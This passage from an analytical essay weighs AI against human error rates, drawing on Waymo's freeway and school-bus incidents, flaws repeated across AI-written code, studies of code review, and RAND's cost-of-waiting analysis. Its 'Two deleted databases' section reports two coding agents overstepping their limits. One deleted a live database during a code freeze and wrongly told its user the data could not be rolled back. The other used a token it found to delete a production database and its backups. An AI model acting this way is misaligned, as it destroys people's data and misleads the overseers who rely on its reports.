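A model also repeats flaws from one kind of application to another. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) found that flaws learned from unrelated kinds of application predicted a model's flaws better than flaws learned from the same kind. For Gemini 3 Pro, a given visible feature of an application came with the same hidden flaw about half the time. An attacker who can guess which model wrote an application may therefore be able to guess where its flaws are without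 seeing the code.

Real AI models therefore fall somewhere between the independent programmers and the all-or-nothing case of the 1,000 firms. They are probably closer to the all-or-nothing case than human programmers are, though the launch-interceptor experiments are the only evidence here that measures both groups. No study has measured how many firms have the same AI-written flaw in use at once, which would settle the question.

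### Waymo's cars and closed freeway lanes

Cars in a robotaxi fleet share nearly all their errors. Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on city streets, but in 2026 they repeatedly made the same dangerous mistake on freeways.

Waymo began offering freeway rides in California in November 2025. On April 11, 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone, and five more cases followed on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars respond to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

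Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which reproduces Waymo's account, the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The recall covered 3,871 driving systems, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect. SFist (2026) reported that Waymo had also suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas that week because of extreme weather, after some of its cars had driven into flooded areas.

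Waymo corrected the software and returned to the freeways over the summer. On November 5, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280, a Waymo car tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, in which police slow all lanes of traffic behind them. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down.

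On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating its driverless cars on the state's freeways. A spokesman told KQED that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working, despite the corrections Waymo had made after May (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, 2026). The order became public on November 17. By then Waymo had also paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. To have the ban lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

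According to Potter, Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and said that the one on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions. The company has a fair point. If only harm counts, the November entries added nothing to the total, and Waymo's average record is as good as before. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) contrasts that record with the ban, though the record doesn't cover freeways.

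The average also describes only harm that has already happened, while the DMV had to consider what might happen next. People also drive into closed lanes, and the DMV gave no figure for how often, but it objected to the recurrence. If one person misreads a row of cones, the next driver will usually read it correctly, but when Waymo's software misread one, three cars entered the same closure, and seven had done so on a single day in May. If a road crew had been in their path, each car would have added to the risk of hitting someone.

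### Whether a shared fault can be fixed everywhere at once

When one person learns to read a construction zone properly, other drivers learn nothing, but a company can correct its software once and copy the fix to every car. In the example of the 1,000 firms, a repair that reached all of them in one day would cut the expected loss to $10 million, half the human figure. If fixes are this quick, the case against the third premise is much weaker.

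Waymo's record on freeways supports part of this. The company took its cars off freeways the day after the May incidents, and nobody could do that with 3,871 human drivers. It began installing the new software on June 16, and by June 29 every car capable of driving without a human had it.

Finding the right correction was slower and less certain. The last car got its update 79 days after the first Phoenix incident. The measures Waymo took in April didn't prevent the seven entries in May, and the June update didn't prevent the three in November. The update may still have made such entries rarer, but checking that would require the number of entries and freeway miles before and after it, and the public accounts give neither in full.

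A similar pattern occurred with school buses. Texas drivers must stop for a school bus that has its lights flashing. In a letter reproduced by NHTSA, the Austin school district counted 19 times in autumn 2025 that Waymo cars illegally passed its buses. Five came after Waymo had assured the district in November that it had updated its software. In one case, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

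Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to stop them from illegally passing school buses. It believed its latest fixes were sufficient and declined Texas officials' request to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The NTSB is investigating further cases in Austin on January 12 and 14, 2026, and Talk1370, a local radio station, reported another on March 25 while children were boarding. Human drivers commit the vast majority of the thousands of such violations in Austin, according to School Bus Fleet, but they also drive far more miles there.

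In both cases Waymo could send a correction to the whole fleet within weeks, but it couldn't be sure the correction was good enough, and an inadequate one also reaches every car. The reply is strongest where stopping is an option, because a company that can withdraw its fleet overnight can limit the harm while its engineers look for the fault, provided it notices the fault and is willing to stop.

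The reply is much weaker for AI-written code. Waymo owns all its cars and can update them itself, but improving a model doesn't fix a flaw it has already written into 1,000 firms' programs. Each firm has to find the flaw, repair its own program and check that the repair doesn't break anything else. If many firms have to do this in the same week, they compete for the same security specialists and the repairs cost more, as in the example.

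### The outages of November 2026

Events in the United States that month gave some idea of what happens when many organisations repair software in a hurry. Within about a week, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded flights nationwide, Microsoft's Outlook email stopped working for many users, and customers of several large banks couldn't use online services. An internal communications system at the National Security Agency (NSA) also failed.

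Officials and security experts blamed the outages on rushed patches for security holes. AI models had become very good at finding these holes, and companies were trying to fix them before attackers could use similar models to exploit them. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to help 3,000 of its own staff with the patching.

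Forlini (2026) reports in *'A failure of implementation': AI played a key role in some outages* that Senator Mark Warner's office linked botched patches to the failures at the NSA and the banks. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told her that teams didn't always have time to test every update fully.

This does not show that AI-written code was at fault. AI's reported role was to find the flaws, many of them in old software, and the accounts don't establish who or what wrote the patches. It isn't certain that patches caused all the outages. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) reports differing explanations from the organizations affected. JPMorgan Chase blamed an internal software bug, the FAA blamed a flood of network traffic that upset old equipment, and Microsoft blamed a months-old bug combined with heavy traffic and reduced server capacity.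 The director of national intelligence saw no sign that the outages were connected. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, told Walker that the outages were ordinary cascading failures and had nothing to do with AI-written code.

The week may also have been less unusual than it felt. Downdetector, which collects complaints about outages, received nearly 6 million reports from American users in seven days, the most in a year. But it recorded only three major outages over 30 days, fewer than the typical five.

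The outages matter to the third premise because they involved a shortage of repair staff. Few people know a system well enough to change it safely, and the surge of newly found flaws required more time than they had. A flaw shared across AI-written code would put the same demand on them, though this surge had a different source.

### How much growth cancels a lower error rate

Even errors that are perfectly independent can add up to more harm if there is enough activity. If the error rate falls by a fraction r, the total number of errors stays the same when exposure grows by a factor of

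1 / (1 − r)

If volume grows beyond this break-even point, there are more errors than before. The table applies the formula to several reductions from the crash and code studies, and to a hypothetical 40% fall in defects.

| Reduction in the error rate | Growth that cancels it |
|---|---|
| 95% (Waymo, serious-injury crashes) | 20-fold |
| 82% (Waymo, injury crashes) | 5.6-fold |
| 68% (IIHS, crashes serious enough to report) | 3.1-fold |
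| 40% (invented, defects in code) | 1.7-fold |
| 26% (Mao and colleagues, alerts per thousand lines) | 1.4-fold |
| 1.5% (Improta and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8, defect findings) | 1.02-fold |

Driving is unlikely to grow enough to cancel Waymo's advantage. For each mile that people no longer drive, its cars could drive 5.6 miles before the number of injury crashes returned to its old level. A robotaxi that drives an empty mile for every mile with a passenger only doubles the mileage. Americans already drive an average of about 26 miles a day, and 5.6 times as much would be nearly 150 miles, or about five hours a day at 30 miles per hour. Empty cars don't take up anybody's time, so robotaxis and delivery vehicles could increase driving more than this calculation suggests, but 5.6-fold growth is still very unlikely.

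Code has a much lower break-even point and no comparable limit on its growth. Suppose a team used to release 100 changes a month, 10 of them with a defect, and an AI code generator cuts the defect rate by 40%, to 6 per hundred. At 167 changes a month the team is back to 10 defects, and at 300 it has 18. Agents can work overnight and a developer can run several at once, so tripling the number of changes is realistic. If Claude Opus 4.8 produces ordinary defects at about the same rate as people, as the study by Improta and colleagues suggests, almost any growth in output means more defects in total.

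More defects don't necessarily mean more harm if, as fffej expects, people write much more code without using proportionally more software. Some of the extra programs will also be worth having despite their faults, just as a blind person's robotaxi trip to see a friend is worthwhile even though it adds to the miles driven. But the third premise is only about harm, and code that nobody would otherwise have written can only add to the total.

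Growing volume also strains the people who fix defects. A team that receives 9 defects a month and can fix 10 keeps up. If an AI code generator cuts defects per change by 40% but doubles the number of changes, the team receives 10.8 defects a month, and its backlog grows by 0.8 a month for as long as this continues.

More users make a shared fault worse in the same way. If 2,000 firms used the model in the earlier example, and specialists could still repair only 50 a day, the last firms would wait 40 days and the firms would lose 41,000 days in total. That is nearly four times the loss for 1,000 firms, although the probability of the flaw has not changed.

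## Catching and undoing errors before they do harm

The break-even figures for growing volume assume that every error does its damage. In practice, people and tools stop many errors first. A reviewer spots the wrong tax rate, or a driver who has drifted out of lane steers back. The third premise therefore depends on one more quantity, the escape probability, which is the chance that an error passes every check and reaches the real world:

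harm = exposure × error rate × escape probability × severity

Suppose a team's programmers make an error in 10% of their changes, and tests and reviewers miss 20% of those errors. Out of 1,000 changes, 100 contain an error and 20 reach users. Now suppose an AI code generator makes an error in only 5% of changes, but reviewers skim its tidy code and miss half of the errors. Out of 1,000 changes, 50 contain an error and 25 reach users, so users encounter more errors even though the generator makes half as many. To let fewer errors through than it does with the programmers' code, the team would have to miss fewer than 40% of the generator's errors.

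Counts of static-analysis findings need to be corrected for the defects that later checks may still catch, but crash rates don't, because a crash happens only after every check has failed.

### Errors on the road and errors in code

The essay *Humans are very reliable agents* estimates that American drivers make a fatal decision about once in ten billion, based on about one road death per 100 million miles and an assumed 100 decisions per mile. One commenter objected that drivers make many wrong decisions and correct most of them with the next one. Another gave some of the credit to the engineers who design roads and vehicles. Both objections are sound. The estimate combines the error rate, the chance that an error goes uncorrected and the chance that a crash kills, so it doesn't show how often drivers err.

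A driver has only seconds to correct a mistake, and nobody can undo a collision. Programmers have much more time. They can test a change, have a colleague review it, release it to a few users and withdraw it if it fails. Suppose a defect breaks one request in 10,000, and the first 1% of users send 100,000 requests in a day. About ten requests fail, and the engineers can withdraw the change before the other 99% of users receive it. This works badly for defects that appear late or go unnoticed. A trial in June won't expose a leap-year defect, and an invoice that is wrong by a few pence won't trigger an alert. Withdrawing the code also doesn't reverse what it has already done, such as sending a payment or leaking a password.

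Code errors also last longer than driving errors. *AI Code Is Self-Driving?* points out that a car perceives the road anew at every moment, so a misjudgement that causes no crash has no effect on the next drive. Bad code stays in the program, and programmers build features on it and write tests around it until removing it takes more work than starting again. The lasting problems that Liu and colleagues tracked in AI-written code fit this account.

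The essay's view of cars is a little too favorable, though. A driving error ends, but the fault behind it stays in the fleet's software until engineers find it, which is why Waymo's cars kept entering closed freeway lanes.

### How well people review AI-written code

Reviewers can't catch errors in code they never open. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had opened in public projects and found that 61% had no recorded review. But in projects that received pull requests from both agents and people, 29% of the agents' pull requests had no review, compared with 35% of the human ones.

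Among reviewed pull requests, 8% of those written by agents were reviewed only by people, compared with 25% of those written by people. Including cases where both people and AI tools commented, a person took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the human-written ones. People may still have contributed less to reviewing the agents' pull requests, since about a quarter of their comments on these were instructions to an AI tool, compared with under 2% on human-written ones.

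Oversight has since increased by one measure. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the human level. However, for 40.1% of agent pull requests, the only person who looked was the developer who had invoked the agent. The comparable figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. That developer knows what the change is for, but also wants it finished. Agents' code receives more independent review than people's code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less otherwise.

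Reviewers may also grow less careful with practice. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents, 11,429 reviews in all. Between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The pull requests stayed about the same size, while approval of human pull requests in the same projects fell. Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this best, but admit that the agents may simply have improved. The drop in comments fits either explanation, since better code gives a reviewer less to comment on.

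In an eye-tracking experiment, *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) asked 32 software practitioners to review four Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of an invented AI tool and showed the same passages without the label to other participants. Participants looked at labelled passages for longer, up to 60% longer where the code was complex. Their eyes moved across the code in similar steps either way, which the researchers took to mean that they were no more thorough. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers didn't score who found them, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped.

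Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, measured how accurately programmers judge assertions, which are lines of code that state what must be true of a result and raise an error if it isn't. They showed 86 Python programmers ten short functions each, with an assertion that a model had written, and asked whether the assertion described the function correctly. The programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the wrong ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Explanations in plain English didn't help overall, and poor ones made people more confident.

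Asking the agent itself is an imperfect remedy. In the project that Leith logged, roughly one in four or five of Claude's answers to the developer contained a factual error. Its statements were 94.3% accurate when it reported a fact and 79.4% accurate when it proposed a design fix.

An escape probability of 50% is therefore believable for subtle errors. The invented team missed more errors in AI-written code than in human code, but these experiments don't show that real reviewers do. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 developers in Bangladesh and found that 99.1% had at some time accepted AI code that later proved to have a subtle bug, but most programmers could probably say the same about a colleague's code. Results after merging point the other way for at least one agent. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared 37,623 agent pull requests with matched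 human ones and found that maintainers reverted those from OpenAI's Codex about half as often as the human ones.

### AI as the reviewer

Teams that can't read all their code increasingly ask a second AI agent to review it. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested how many real bugs such a reviewer finds in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* They traced 1,000 bugs in public projects to the changes that introduced them, then asked agents to review those changes without telling them that anything was wrong. A bug counted as found if one of the agent's first five comments identified it. Claude Opus 5 found 71.9% of the bugs, at about $3 and ten minutes per review. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, found 47.7%.

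Opus 5 found 64.2% of the bugs that human reviewers had let through, so adding it to human review could cut the chance of missing bugs of this kind by nearly two-thirds. The agents did noticeably worse on 800 changes from one large company's private code, where reviewers more often needed knowledge that wasn't in the change itself. People were better than the agents at spotting code that would be hard to maintain.

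The benchmark doesn't count false alarms, which also matter. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), AI reviewers accepted only 0.8% of buggy test programs but rejected 16% of sound ones when they had to explain each rejection and fix the code. If 5 changes in 100 are faulty, a reviewer like this would stop all 5 and about 15 sound ones as well. Three-quarters of its objections would be wrong, and people may start to ignore them all.

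Automatic repair has a similar weakness. In Surikov's repair tests, security findings fell by an average of 57% when the model had the scanners' reports and by 42% when it didn't. The same scanners then graded the result, so the 57% is partly due to the model targeting what those scanners flag.

Miss rates can be multiplied only if the checks fail independently. If tests miss 30% of errors and an AI reviewer misses half of those, 15% escape. If the model that misunderstood the task also wrote the tests and did the review, the share that escapes could be close to 30%, because the reviewer would repeat the misunderstanding.

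### Two deleted databases

Some agents can do more than write code. They can run commands on live systems, where none of the checks before a release apply.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was trying out Replit, whose AI agent builds and runs applications. The agent deleted his live database during a code freeze he had declared, when it was supposed to change nothing. According to Fortune (2025), it told him that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data himself.

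Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. He said engineers had worked over the weekend to separate test databases from live ones automatically, and that the company was building a mode in which the agent could plan but not act. NDTV (2025) reports that he also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. The Stack was less impressed by the episode, partly because Lemkin had believed the agent's message that the data was lost. According to Replit's current documentation, undoing an agent's work restores the files and the test database but does not affect the live database, which has a separate recovery system.

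In a worse case in April 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor deleted the live database and all backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

Abdelwahab gave the account of Railway, which hosted the database. The agent had found an access token, a kind of password for programs, on the user's machine. It sent a valid deletion command, which Railway's system carried out as it would have a person's. Railway had an undo period for deletions, but it didn't cover commands from programs. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that Railway recovered the data and closed this gap, so deletions now take effect only after 48 hours.

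An agent with the password to a live database is like a self-driving car in that its errors take effect within seconds. Replit reduced what its agent could reach, and Railway gave people time to object. Neither remedy required the agent to make fewer errors, and both also protect customers from an employee who types the wrong command. Two incidents are too few to tell whether agents delete databases more often than people do, but they show that permissions and backups can matter more than the error rate.

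### Why attackers make the average a poor guide

Judging code by its average failure rate means assuming that users come across defects by chance. If a defect appears on one input in a billion, a small business may never see it, but an attacker who finds that input can send it every time.

Suppose that an application has 100 functions that accept data from strangers, and that each has a 5% chance of containing a flaw an attacker could use. The chance that at least one is flawed is

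1 − (1 − 0.05)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

Halving the flaw rate to 2.5% halves the expected number of flaws, but the chance of at least one is still 92%. To bring it down to 10%, the rate would have to fall to about 0.1%, a fifty-fold reduction. A code generator can be twice as good as a human programmer on average and leave an application almost as easy to break into. (Attackers don't always need just one flaw, and a good design limits what they can reach from it.)

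AI makes it easier to search for security flaws too, as the rush of patches before the November 2026 outages showed. Attackers also benefit when models repeat the same flaws across applications. Defenders can run the same search first, but they have to find every serious flaw and repair it without breaking anything.

Developers don't always ask for security. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), 14 participants worked with AI coding assistants on tasks with unstated security requirements. Most said they didn't fully trust AI with security, yet none mentioned security in their first prompt, and only two noticed the unstated problems without help.

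Few people try to make robotaxis crash, so average crash rates describe their risks fairly well. For software that strangers can reach, average failure rates measure the risk of accidental failures much better than the risk of break-ins.

### What tests and proofs can catch

An ordinary test checks one example that the programmer thought of. A property-based test instead checks a rule, such as that a transfer must leave the combined balance of two accounts unchanged, on hundreds of generated cases. If a defect appears on a fraction q of inputs, the chance that n random cases expose it is

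1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

A test of 500 cases has a 99.3% chance of revealing a defect that affects 1% of inputs, but only a 0.05% chance of revealing one that affects one input in a million. A launch-interceptor program that fails on 387 inputs in a million, the average for the AI agents, has a 93% chance of passing 200 random tests. Testing tools improve the odds of finding a defect by favouring awkward inputs such as zero or an empty list, but an attacker can look for the awkward input that the tool never tried.

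Tests also have to check for the right behavior, because a test written to match what the program does now will pass even if the program is wrong. The review article *Vibe Coding* (2026) concludes that AI-written tests often run and pass but are worse than human-written tests at detecting faults.

A machine-checked proof shows that, for every input, the code obeys its specification, the precise statement of what the program must do. If the proof is valid and its assumptions about the hardware and surrounding software hold, the probability that a violation of the specification escapes detection is practically zero, however long an attacker searches for one.

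The specification itself can also be wrong. In an example from Kaufman and Murali, a model wrote an assertion for a function that reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than some threshold. The assertion checked only "yes" answers, so a prover could prove a function correct even if it always answered "no". The assertion also ignored pairs of equal numbers, so a correct function would violate it when given a list like 2, 2.

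Other mistakes break rules that appear nowhere in the code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on planted bugs that were wrong only by an industry's conventions, such as dividing an annual insurance premium by 365 when the insurer must use the actual number of days. The reviewers caught anywhere from none to all of them, depending on the bug and the model. The experiments used only five functions each, but the difficulty is general, since a proof that the code meets its specification won't reveal the mistake if the specification also uses 365.

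A proof also doesn't show whether software should be built a certain way. Someone could prove that the yoga teacher's page encrypts every card number it stores, even though the page shouldn't store them.

AI has mainly reduced the human work needed to write a proof. Kleppmann's example of how much work this used to take is seL4, a small operating-system core of about 8,700 lines, whose proof took some 20 person-years. When a model writes the proof, a failed attempt uses only computing time. The specification still takes a lot of human work, because a person has to decide what the program should do and recognise a statement that gets it wrong. The programmers in the assertion experiment were no better than chance at recognising such statements. AI-written proofs should therefore help most where the right rule is short and easy to agree on, such as that a transfer neither creates nor destroys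 money.

### Whether AI coders owe more assurance than people

Ivan Gavran argues in *AI drivers cannot just pass the road test* that an AI should have to do more than a person to earn the same trust. A learner driver takes a written exam, drives for about an hour, and may then drive alone for decades. Existing AI systems could easily pass that exam. He thinks we trust the learner because they passed and because they are human, and we know roughly how people behave outside the exam.

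He applies the same reasoning to code. A few tests are often enough for a human programmer's code because reviewers can guess which mistakes a person is likely to make. An AI agent "could make much weirder and less predictable mistakes", so it should supply far more tests or, better still, a formal model, which is a mathematical description of how the system should behave. A tool can use the model to generate tests for the real code.

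But the agent could also do the extra work. Asking a human programmer for 5,000 tests and a formal model would be unreasonable for most projects, while an agent might produce both overnight. If the extra work takes little effort, a stricter standard for AI needn't slow anyone down, and people could start to apply it to human-written code too.

I think the reply is right about tests that follow from a clear rule and weaker where the agent has misunderstood the request, because its tests and its model may both contain the misunderstanding. Gavran's premise also needs some adjustment. In the launch-interceptor experiment, many agents made the same geometry mistake, so engineers can learn what an AI model tends to get wrong and test for it. They may have to learn this again for the next one, whereas the ways people misread a specification have changed little since 1986.

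### How many errors different kinds of software can bear

How much error a program can tolerate depends on whom the errors harm, whether anyone can undo the harm, and whether the program attracts attackers. The table lists kinds of software from most to least tolerant of error.

| Software | Who suffers from an error | Can someone undo the harm? | Interest to attackers | Reasonable minimum of checking |
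|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throwaway prototype with invented data | Its maker | Yes, by deleting it | None | Try it out |
| Script for one's own files | Its owner | Yes, with a backup | Very little | Run it on copies first |
| Internal sales report | Colleagues who act on wrong figures | Usually, once someone notices | Low | Compare it with known totals |
| Public website without accounts | Visitors | Mostly, by restoring the old version | Moderate | Tests and a gradual release |
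| Service that stores personal data | Its customers | Outages yes, leaks no | High | Independent security review as well |
| Payments | Customers and merchants | Only in part, and slowly | Very high | All of these, plus property-based tests or proofs of the main rules |

A payment system with half as many flaws as one written by the average programmer may still be unfit to release. The acceptable error rate is even lower for software that can kill people, and regulators often require certification before use.

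A program's place in the table can change with its permissions. A script that tidies test data belongs near the top if it can reach only test data. If it can also find a token for the live database, as the agent at PocketOS did, it needs the safeguards required for that database.

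## Whether less harm in total is enough

The fourth premise is that a machine's remaining errors are acceptable if it errs less often than the right human benchmark and its errors do less harm in total. The best support for this premise is an estimate of how many people would die while regulators waited for something better.

### The cost of waiting for safer cars

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, researchers at RAND, made that estimate in *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report on when to let the public use self-driving cars. They compared releasing the cars once they were 10% safer than the average American driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, the 10% policy saved more lives in nearly all the conditions they tried over the short term, and in all of them over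 the long term.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios. In one, cars that are 10% safer than people go on sale in 2020. They are about 90% safer by 2035, and after 40 years they cover 80% of miles driven in the United States. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In the other, nearly perfect cars go on sale in 2040. People adopt them faster, so they cover 80% of miles after 30 years, but by 2070 they have saved only 580,000 lives.

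A simplified version of the model shows where the difference comes from. In any year,

lives saved = N × s × r

where N is the number of people who would die if humans did all the driving, s is the share of miles that self-driving cars cover, and r is the fraction by which those cars cut the death rate. The table sets N at 37,000, roughly the toll in 2016, and lets s and r rise in straight lines over 50 years.

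| What happens | Lives saved over 50 years |
|---|---|
| Release now, cars improve from 10% to 90% safer in 15 years | 777,000 |
| Wait 20 years, then release cars that are 90% safer | 400,000 |
| Wait 6 years, then release cars that are 90% safer | 773,000 |
| Release now, cars never become more than 10% safer | 89,000 |
| Release now, a disaster in year 5 halts the cars for 20 years, then 90% safer cars return | 280,000 |

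The first two totals are lower than RAND's, partly because travel doesn't grow in this version, but early release still saves nearly twice as many lives as waiting 20 years. Only 7% of those lives are saved in the first 15 years, when the cars are few and still improving. The early cars matter mainly because they start the growth that later makes good cars common.

### How well the assumptions hold

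Kalra and Groves (2017) state in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that the model doesn't predict how fast self-driving cars will spread or improve. Users supply those assumptions and see the results. Russ Martin of the Governors Highway Safety Association called the analysis "deeply speculative" when it came out, according to Medical Xpress (2017). RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband had co-founded a self-driving company, but said he had no influence on the report.

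One assumption is that the cars improve faster once many of them are on the road. Waymo's record only weakly supports this. Its cars' advantage over human drivers in injury crashes was almost as large after 7.1 million driverless miles as after 271 million. The cars moved into harder districts in the meantime, so they may have improved more than this suggests. But Waymo reached most of its advantage with a small fleet, simulation and test drives, without asking the public to accept cars that were 10% better than human drivers. If a company can do that in six years instead of twenty, the table shows that waiting causes almost no extra harm, because buyers adopt the safer cars faster.

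Kalra and Groves also measured the cars against the average driver, but the people who switch may not be average. If someone whose risk of a fatal crash is 30% below average moves to a car that is only 10% below average, her risk rises by 29%. This objection is weaker for Waymo's cars, since few human drivers are likely to have injury rates as low as theirs. If a drunk person takes a robotaxi home instead of driving, the gain is much larger than it would be for an average driver. Some passengers would otherwise have taken a bus or train. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that public transport is far safer than human driving, so a robotaxi that only matched human drivers would put those passengers at more risk. It could also take fares from the bus service and weaken it for everyone else.

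The cars have also spread much more slowly than in RAND's scenario. The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* counts fewer than 4,000 robotaxis in the United States, against 285 million registered vehicles, and cites a forecast that self-driving vehicles will make up 0.5% of the American light-vehicle market by 2035. At four million miles a week, Waymo drives about one of every 15,000 miles driven in the United States. Human drivers covering the same distance in a year would have about five fatal crashes, and 640 more injury crashes than Waymo's cars.

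A one-year pause today would therefore directly add at most about five fatal crashes. If the pause also delayed all later growth by a year, the simplified model would lose its last and best year, when about 27,000 lives would be saved. People who say that delay would lead to tens of thousands of deaths are relying on this second effect, and nobody knows how much a short pause would slow growth over decades.

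A disaster could also halt the technology. Kalra warned that a backlash against even a relatively safe car could "grind the industry to a halt", and thought the best policy probably lay somewhere between releasing cars that are barely better than average and waiting for near-perfect ones. Groves feared a delay of 20 years, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*. In the simplified model, a 20-year halt cuts the lives saved from 777,000 to 280,000. Early release would still save more lives than a 20-year wait unless the chance of such a halt were above about 75%. But if a six-year wait would prevent the halt, even a small chance of one makes early release the worse choice. These results support Kalra's middle course.

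So far, a bad crash has stopped one company but not the industry. Cruise ended its driverless service after its car dragged a pedestrian in 2023, while Waymo kept expanding.

### What waiting costs in software

The argument from lives lost doesn't apply as easily to code. A robotaxi ride usually replaces a more dangerous ride, so delaying robotaxis leads to more injuries. A new program often replaces nothing, so delaying its release by a week means its users go without it for another week.

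Teams can compare the loss from waiting for a check with the loss the check would prevent. Suppose a payment page would earn a shop $500 a day, and a security review would take five days. Waiting would cost $2,500. If the review lowers the chance of a $200,000 break-in from 4% to 1%, it prevents $6,000 of expected loss, so the shop should wait, even if the page is already better than a typical programmer's.

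The balance changes when attackers are exploiting a flaw in a live system. If they steal $50,000 a day, a five-day review of the repair costs $250,000. An hour of testing costs only about $2,000, which is worth paying to reduce the risk of a repair that takes the system down. The teams that rushed out patches before the outages of November 2026 faced this choice, and some apparently tested too little.

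Software developers also learn from real use, as the makers of self-driving cars do. They rarely need to expose every user to a change, because they can try it on a small group first. A software company that skips its checks can therefore seldom argue that people would have suffered more while it ran them.

### Who bears the harm that remains

Total harm can fall while some people become less safe. The ethicist Patrick Lin argued that society might reject a technology that saved lives overall but killed more cyclists, according to *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020). *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) cites a similar case, in which occupant deaths fall by 1,000 and pedestrian deaths rise by 100. That is a net gain of 900 lives, but the pedestrians who die get nothing in return for the extra risk.

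Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, adds wealth to the example. He imagines robotaxis whose affluent passengers never die, while the risk to poorer pedestrians triples. A little over 7,000 pedestrians die on American roads each year. Tripling that would give about 22,000 deaths, well below the present total of around 40,000 road deaths. Under the fourth premise, this would be an improvement worth having, but the pedestrians would have good reason to disagree.

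Defenders of the premise can reply that human driving also distributes harm unfairly. Pedestrians die from other people's speeding and drinking, and refusing a safer car keeps them exposed to that risk. Waymo's data also show the opposite pattern from Koopman's example, because its cars' advantage over human drivers is larger for injury crashes with pedestrians than for injury crashes overall.

The reply works for pedestrians as a whole, but averages for large groups can hide harm to smaller ones, such as road workers on closed freeway lanes. Crash records also leave out some victims, such as a person in a burning house when a stalled robotaxi delays the fire engine. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents of interference by robotaxis. Koopman and Widen note that 11 occurred around the Tenderloin, a small and poor district. The district also has some of the city's heaviest demand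 for emergency services, which may explain the cluster. Nobody definitively showed that any of the incidents injured a person.

A rule against making anyone worse off would be too strict. It would block every new technology, because each will kill somebody who would otherwise have lived. A workable rule protects groups that regulators can identify beforehand and whose exposure they can measure. The safeguard in the rule from Families for Safe Streets takes this approach, as does the European Commission's expert report on the ethics of automated vehicles, which holds that no category of road user should face more harm than before, even if total harm falls.

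Regulators can sometimes protect the people a safety technology harms without giving up its overall benefit. Early American airbags saved many adults but killed some children and short adults in slow crashes. To prevent such deaths while keeping airbags, regulators allowed weaker inflation and later required airbags that adjust to the person in the seat.

Software can concentrate its errors in the same way. Suppose a bank's old form for opening accounts fails at random for 2 customers in 1,000, who try again and succeed. An AI-written replacement fails for only 1 in 1,000, but these are all people whose names contain an apostrophe or an unfamiliar letter, and it fails every time they try. The error rate has halved, but those customers can no longer open an account. Counting failures by customer as well as by request would reveal this, and the repair would probably take an afternoon.

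### Risks that people did not choose

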